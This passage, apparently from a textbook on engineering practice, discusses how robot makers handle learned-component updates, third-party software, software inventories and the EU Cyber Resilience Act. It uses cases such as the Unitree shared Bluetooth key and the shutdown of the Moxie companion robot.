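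Suppose an FDA-regulated care robot uses a learned component to detect when a patient has fallen. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the component on recordings from more hospitals if the new version detects at least 95% of falls in a fixed test set. That condition alone would permit the problem in the earlier example, where average performance improved but performance for wheelchair users got worse. A better plan would also prohibit updates that make the detection rate drop by more than one percentage point for any group of patients, and would limit how many previously detected falls the new version could miss. Making the robot lift patients would be outside the plan and need a new application.

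This approach suits machine learning because manufacturers can predict that they will retrain a model even when they cannot predict the results. Its weakness is that the manufacturer and the FDA have to think of the relevant tests years ahead. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications, which require a new assessment.

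Requiring approval can also make people less safe if it delays a repair. Waymo started installing its hotfix within six days of deciding on it, and a three-month review would have left the faulty software on the road for most of a school term. One way to avoid this is to let manufacturers narrow a device's operating limits immediately, but require approval before they widen them again. The review would then delay only the return to normal service.

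Neither the UN regulation nor the FDA's system covers a sidewalk delivery robot, so its manufacturer has to set its own rules, and in the EU it may be liable for a faulty update. The manufacturer could let the engineer on call lower the robots' top speed at any hour, but require the safety team's agreement to raise it. Changes that look cautious still need testing, because a robot that stops for every uncertain object will eventually stop for a plastic bag in the middle of a crossing.

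## Third-party components, security support and end of life

A manufacturer may also have to update its robots because of a fault in software its own engineers did not write. The delivery robot depends on an operating system, a robotics framework, libraries for video and networking, a pretrained image model and several cloud services. Outside organisations decide when to change each of these and how long to support it, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the finished robot.

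### Building on other people's work

Berger suggests that before adopting a third-party component, engineers should ask whether the project publishes stable releases as well as experimental ones, and how active and responsive its developers are.

How engineers add a component also affects how easily they can correct it later. If they install a library as a separate package, they can usually swap in a corrected version and rerun the tests. If they copied its source code into their own project years ago, nobody may remember it is there. They can avoid these problems by writing their own version, but no other users will help to find its faults.

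Support for a component often ends before the robot that uses it wears out. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework whose long-term versions each receive five years of fixes. Support for the version released in May 2024 ends in May 2029, so a robot that goes on sale with it in December 2027 has only 17 months of outside support left. After that, the manufacturer must either fix flaws itself or move its robots to a newer version and retest everything that depends on the framework.

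Licences can cause trouble when a prototype becomes a product. The Egyptian team trained its detector on KITTI, a driving dataset licensed only for non-commercial use. That suits a university project, but a company selling the same detector would probably need permission or different training data. If it discovered this after launch, it would have to retrain and retest the detector.

Some flaws in third-party components are deliberate. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years helping the project's overstretched maintainer and had gained the right to publish releases. Anyone who judged the project by how active its developers were might have rated it more highly after the attacker joined.

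A pretrained model can contain faults that are even harder to find. Robot companies often start with a general image model that someone else trained on millions of pictures, then train it further on pictures of their own. If the original pictures included few wheelchair users, the finished detector may be worse at recognising wheelchair users. The company usually can't inspect the original pictures, so it has to test the detector for this weakness itself.

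Suppliers also withdraw services. In August 2023 Google closed IoT Core, which connected devices to its cloud, a year after announcing the closure. A year is long enough to move robots that accept over-the-air updates, but not devices with the supplier's address fixed in their hardware. Engineers can make the move easier by having the robots contact an address that the company owns and can redirect to another supplier.

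### What an inventory finds and misses

In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library for recording events, and organisations everywhere had to find out whether they used it. A US government review board later reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. A software bill of materials makes that search much quicker. It is a machine-readable inventory of a product's components, normally with their versions and suppliers.

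Suppose someone announces a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of the library that decodes video on the delivery robot. A program compares the announcement with the inventory for each software release and finds that 1,400 of the company's 2,000 robots run version 2.3. Engineers then check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The flaw may be nearly impossible to exploit if the library only handles pictures from the robot's own cameras, but the company needs to act that day if the library also opens videos that customers send from their phones.

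Many software inventories list too few levels of dependencies. The EU's new law on the security of connected products requires them to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly. If a robot's software uses 40 packages directly and each of those uses eight others, a minimal inventory lists 40 of 360. Google researchers found that in over 80% of the Java packages affected by the Log4j flaw, Log4j was more than one level down. Since build tools can list every level automatically, engineers have little reason to list only the first.

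Learned components are harder to list usefully. An inventory can hold a model's name, version and digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the file). The fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered the file, but not how well the model recognises people. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in code, so a robot company would not learn from them that a popular image model misses people in wheelchairs. If engineers retrain a model for their robot, its fingerprint changes, and a search for the original model will not find the robot's version unless they recorded where it came from. If the model runs in a supplier's cloud, the supplier may replace it without changing its name.

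CycloneDX and SPDX, the two most common inventory formats, now have fields for models and datasets, but suppliers often don't disclose what data they trained on. A careful engineer would record the source and licence of the original model, the data her company added, and the groups of people for whom the model performed poorly in tests. She should also note any supplier that refused to describe its data, because the safety case then has to rely on her company's own tests.

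### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) makes much of this work compulsory for manufacturers. It covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. According to a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a manufacturer's cloud software counts as part of the product if the product needs it for any of its functions, such as receiving commands, regardless of who operates the servers. The delivery robot's route planner would therefore count as part of the robot. A standard storage service that the company rents would not, but engineers still have to assess the risks of relying on it.

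The Act does not cover cars and lorries, medical devices or products certified under EU aviation law. Robotaxis are therefore excluded and are subject to separate rules, mainly UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. But a company that sells the same lidar to carmakers and robot makers is covered. The Act applies to products supplied to others, so it may also exclude a company that builds robots only for its own use.

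Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. The table follows the text on EUR-Lex.

| Stage | What the manufacturer must do | Work for its engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing components | Take care that outside components, including free ones, do not weaken the product's security | Write down what the robot needs from each component and check that it delivers this |
| Design | Assess the risks, use secure default settings, control access and make security updates possible | List likely attacks and test the defences against them |
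| Release | Sell the product without known exploitable flaws | Check the inventory against vulnerability databases |
| Support period | Fix flaws without delay and test security regularly | Maintain the inventory, write fixes and revise the tests as new threats appear |
| Attack or serious incident | Warn the authorities and affected users | Establish what happened, and when the company became sure of it |
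| End of support | Tell users, where technically feasible, that support has ended | Build the notice into the product and explain how to erase its data |

These duties fall on the manufacturer, not on the engineers it employs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that contributing code to an open-source library does not make an engineer responsible for it unless she also controls its development and releases.

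Orrick also reports that under the Commission's final guidance, published in July 2026, manufacturers may not use cost or their own appetite for risk to decide which security risks are acceptable. This is stricter than Learned Hand's test, which lets a company omit a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. If a robot maker cannot make remote driving secure enough, it may have to remove that function. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, so there will still be arguments about how much is enough.

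A warning in the manual is a poor substitute for a secure design. For example, *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security firm SCHUTZWERK, says that telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks does not replace checking who is sending it commands. This applies especially to a delivery robot, which works on public streets near strangers' phones.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features. This is also good safety practice, because if a security fix for a video library is bundled with a retrained pedestrian detector, engineers can't release the fix until they have finished testing the detector.

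A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an outside component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. It need not report the flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. When a library has been abandoned, the manufacturer is left to make all the repairs itself.

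Companies don't yet have an easy way to show that they comply with the Act. It presumes that a product meets its requirements if the product follows officially recognised standards, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that the EU had not recognised any for this purpose by July. Engineers designing a robot for sale in 2028 may have to write their own argument that it complies, much as they do in a safety case.

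### The five-year rule

The support period is how long a manufacturer commits to fixing security flaws in a product. The Act requires it to match the time people can be expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. A delivery robot built to work for eight years therefore needs about eight years of support, and a toy drone expected to wear out after three years needs three. The manufacturer must record its reasons for choosing the period and tell buyers the month and year in which support will end.

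The European Commission's draft counts each physical unit as a separate product. A company that sells the same robot model for four years will therefore have to support it for at least nine years if people use each robot for five years or more. An engineer who chooses a framework with five years of support should plan for the remaining four years.

The Act lets a company stop fixing older versions of its software if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra costs, such as buying new hardware. Testing and configuring the new version do not count as extra costs. If the latest version needs a faster computer than the customer's robot has, the company generally cannot use this exception. Spare computing capacity can therefore also save a manufacturer from maintaining several versions at once.

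Each security update must stay available for ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later. A customer who finds a robot in a warehouse can then at least install the fixes the maker has already issued.

Robots sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Even a small change can count as substantial, depending on its effect. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of adding a "remember me" login, which may create a new way to steal access. The draft would have required the whole product to comply after such a change, but Orrick reports that the final guidance does not go that far for older products.

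### Reporting an attack

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already sold. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and then a final report. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

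A company becomes aware of an exploited flaw when an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that an attacker has used it. Suppose a customer complains on Monday that a robot drove off by itself, and at 3 p.m. on Tuesday engineers establish that an attacker used the flaw in the video library. The early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and the notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. A company could delay the deadline by investigating slowly, although the Commission expects prompt action. When the official reporting platform opened, it did not record when a company became aware, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so engineers need to keep their own dated notes.

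The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report attacks on all products within its scope that were sold before December 2027, and it does not tie this duty to the support period. The Commission's final guidance, which is not binding, confirms that reporting continues after support ends, as both Addleshaw Goddard and SCHUTZWERK point out. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, differs from this reading. It says the duty covers older products "if currently available on the EU market", which would exempt a robot that went out of production last year. The Commission's guidance fits the wording of the Act better than the Irish summary does.

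A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on a ten-year-old robot within 24 hours, even though the Act does not require it to fix the robot. It must also tell affected users how they can protect themselves. But the Act does not require companies to keep looking for attacks on products they no longer support, and companies that stop looking will find fewer attacks to report.

Breaking the reporting rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Micro and small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Some provisions started early, but those on fines did not, and they appear to take effect only in December 2027.

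### One key for every robot

In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a serious flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including four-legged models and the G1, a humanoid weighing about 35 kg. Owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over a Bluetooth connection, which relied on the same secret key in every robot. Someone who knew the key could take full control of a robot within Bluetooth range, and that robot could then attack others nearby.

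The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. They said it stopped replying in July, so they went public. At the end of September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Publishing the flaw helped attackers as well as owners, but after four months with little progress, the researchers had reason to think another private email would achieve nothing.

Using one key for all 2,000 robots is a poor design because an attacker who takes one robot apart and extracts its key has the key to all of them. If each robot has its own key, the same attack compromises only that robot. Writing a different key into each robot at the factory is cheap, but the company needs a secure way to create and track the keys.

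Replacing a shared key later is much harder. The company has to change it in every robot and in the phone app that connects to the robots. Robots that are switched off or still in their boxes will miss the update. If the new app still accepts the old key so that those robots work, an attacker may be able to use that key too. If the app refuses the old key, some owners can't set up the robot they have just bought. A new shared key also only helps until somebody takes apart an updated robot and extracts it.

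A key that exists only on a server is easier to change. Earlier in 2025, the same researchers had reported a hidden remote-access service on the Go1, an older Unitree robot. Unitree said that attackers had obtained the management key for this third-party service, and that it had changed the key and shut the service down. It could do this without changing anything on the robots. This is also a good reason to list outside services in the inventory, since few Go1 owners could have known that this one existed.

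The Cyber Resilience Act would address much of what went wrong. From December 2027, manufacturers selling in the EU must control access properly, have a policy for handling reports from researchers, and give users a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools. But the reporting duty already in force might not have applied to the Bluetooth flaw. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency says that a published attack method does not make a flaw "actively exploited" unless someone has been seen using it. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready* that the duty to report does not itself oblige a company to fix anything.

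### Moxie

A device can also lose its main function without any flaw or attack. Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children aged about five to ten and helped them practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, the US company Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. Moxie's conversations depended on language models in the cloud, so the robot would no longer be able to talk with children once the company stopped paying for the servers.

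Embodied gave very little notice and at first could not say when the shutdown would happen. Parents had to explain to young children why their robot would soon stop talking. The company offered no general refunds and said only that it would try to repay people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days.

Later that month Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run a replacement server on its own computer, and an over-the-air update that lets the robot connect to it. Owners had to install the update while the company's own servers were still running. The release was generous for a company with no money, but it only partly solved the problem. A parent had to be comfortable setting up a server, and the conversations still normally needed a paid OpenAI account. The parent also became the operator of a machine that talks to a child, with no company to call if it said something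 harmful.

When a company like Embodied closes, its customer database, including children's data, can be one of the few things it has left to sell. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, to stop it selling customer records that it had promised never to share. Engineers can limit this problem years earlier by storing as little data as possible and deleting it on a schedule. They should also let families erase the rest themselves, because the company's staff may be gone by then.

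### Is there a duty to keep devices working?

A company that sells a device for $799 should arguably keep it working for a reasonable time. Most buyers think they are buying a robot, not access to a server that may soon shut down. The company also chose to make the device depend on the cloud, and it knows far more than its customers about how long its money will last.

But an insolvent company cannot pay for servers or engineers, and whoever winds it up has to consider all its creditors. A customer who is owed a refund usually has to wait behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets. A duty that begins only at insolvency therefore does little for customers, so it has to apply while the company is still solvent.

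A manufacturer could set aside money from each sale to keep the cloud service running for a time if the company fails. Suppose the service costs $3 per robot per month (an invented figure). Five years of service would cost $180, or 23% of Moxie's price, which many start-ups could not afford to set aside. Six months would cost $18, a little over 2%. A separate trust would have to hold the money, since creditors might otherwise take it. Six months of service would give families time to save their data, install a final update and prepare their children for losing the robot.

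A basic offline mode is often a better investment. Without a connection, a toy robot could still play stored games, and a care robot must at least be able to lower a patient safely. The company can also prepare its code for release, but it may not have the right to publish other parties' components, so engineers also need a good inventory for this purpose. Robots that accept only software signed by the manufacturer will need a final update that lets owners install their own software. Engineers need to design that update carefully because it could also let attackers install software.

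When support ends, a sensible duty would be to preserve the functions that are safe without it and switch off the others. A talking toy without security updates is mainly a risk to privacy, but a 35 kg humanoid robot with a known flaw could injure someone. If a delivery company fails, somebody should collect its robots from the pavement rather than hand the controls to anyone who wants them.

The law requires much less than this. From December 2027, a manufacturer that is closing and can no longer comply with the Cyber Resilience Act must tell the authorities before it closes and, as far as possible, its users. The Act does not require it to keep the cloud service running, pay refunds or release its code. The duty to support a product concerns security flaws, so even a solvent company could meet it while withdrawing features, though contract and consumer law may give buyers a claim.

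EU consumers may have a better claim against the seller. Under Directive 2019/771, the seller must ensure that they receive the updates needed to keep the product in line with what was promised. If the sale includes a continuous digital service, the seller is also liable for faults in that service for at least two years. This helps a family that bought its robot from a large retailer, but not one that bought directly from a maker with no money left. In the United States, no general federal law sets a support period. Federal Trade Commission staff looked at 184 connected products in 2024 and found that, for almost 89% of them, the maker's website did not state how long updates would be provided.

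Engineers should plan ahead for the last few weeks of a product's life. In those weeks, they should test the offline mode on robots that customers own, revoke the passwords and keys that outside services still accept, and turn off remote control. Somebody also has to keep paying for the company's domain name. If the registration lapses while robots are still trying to connect, a stranger can buy the domain for a few dollars and receive the robots' messages.
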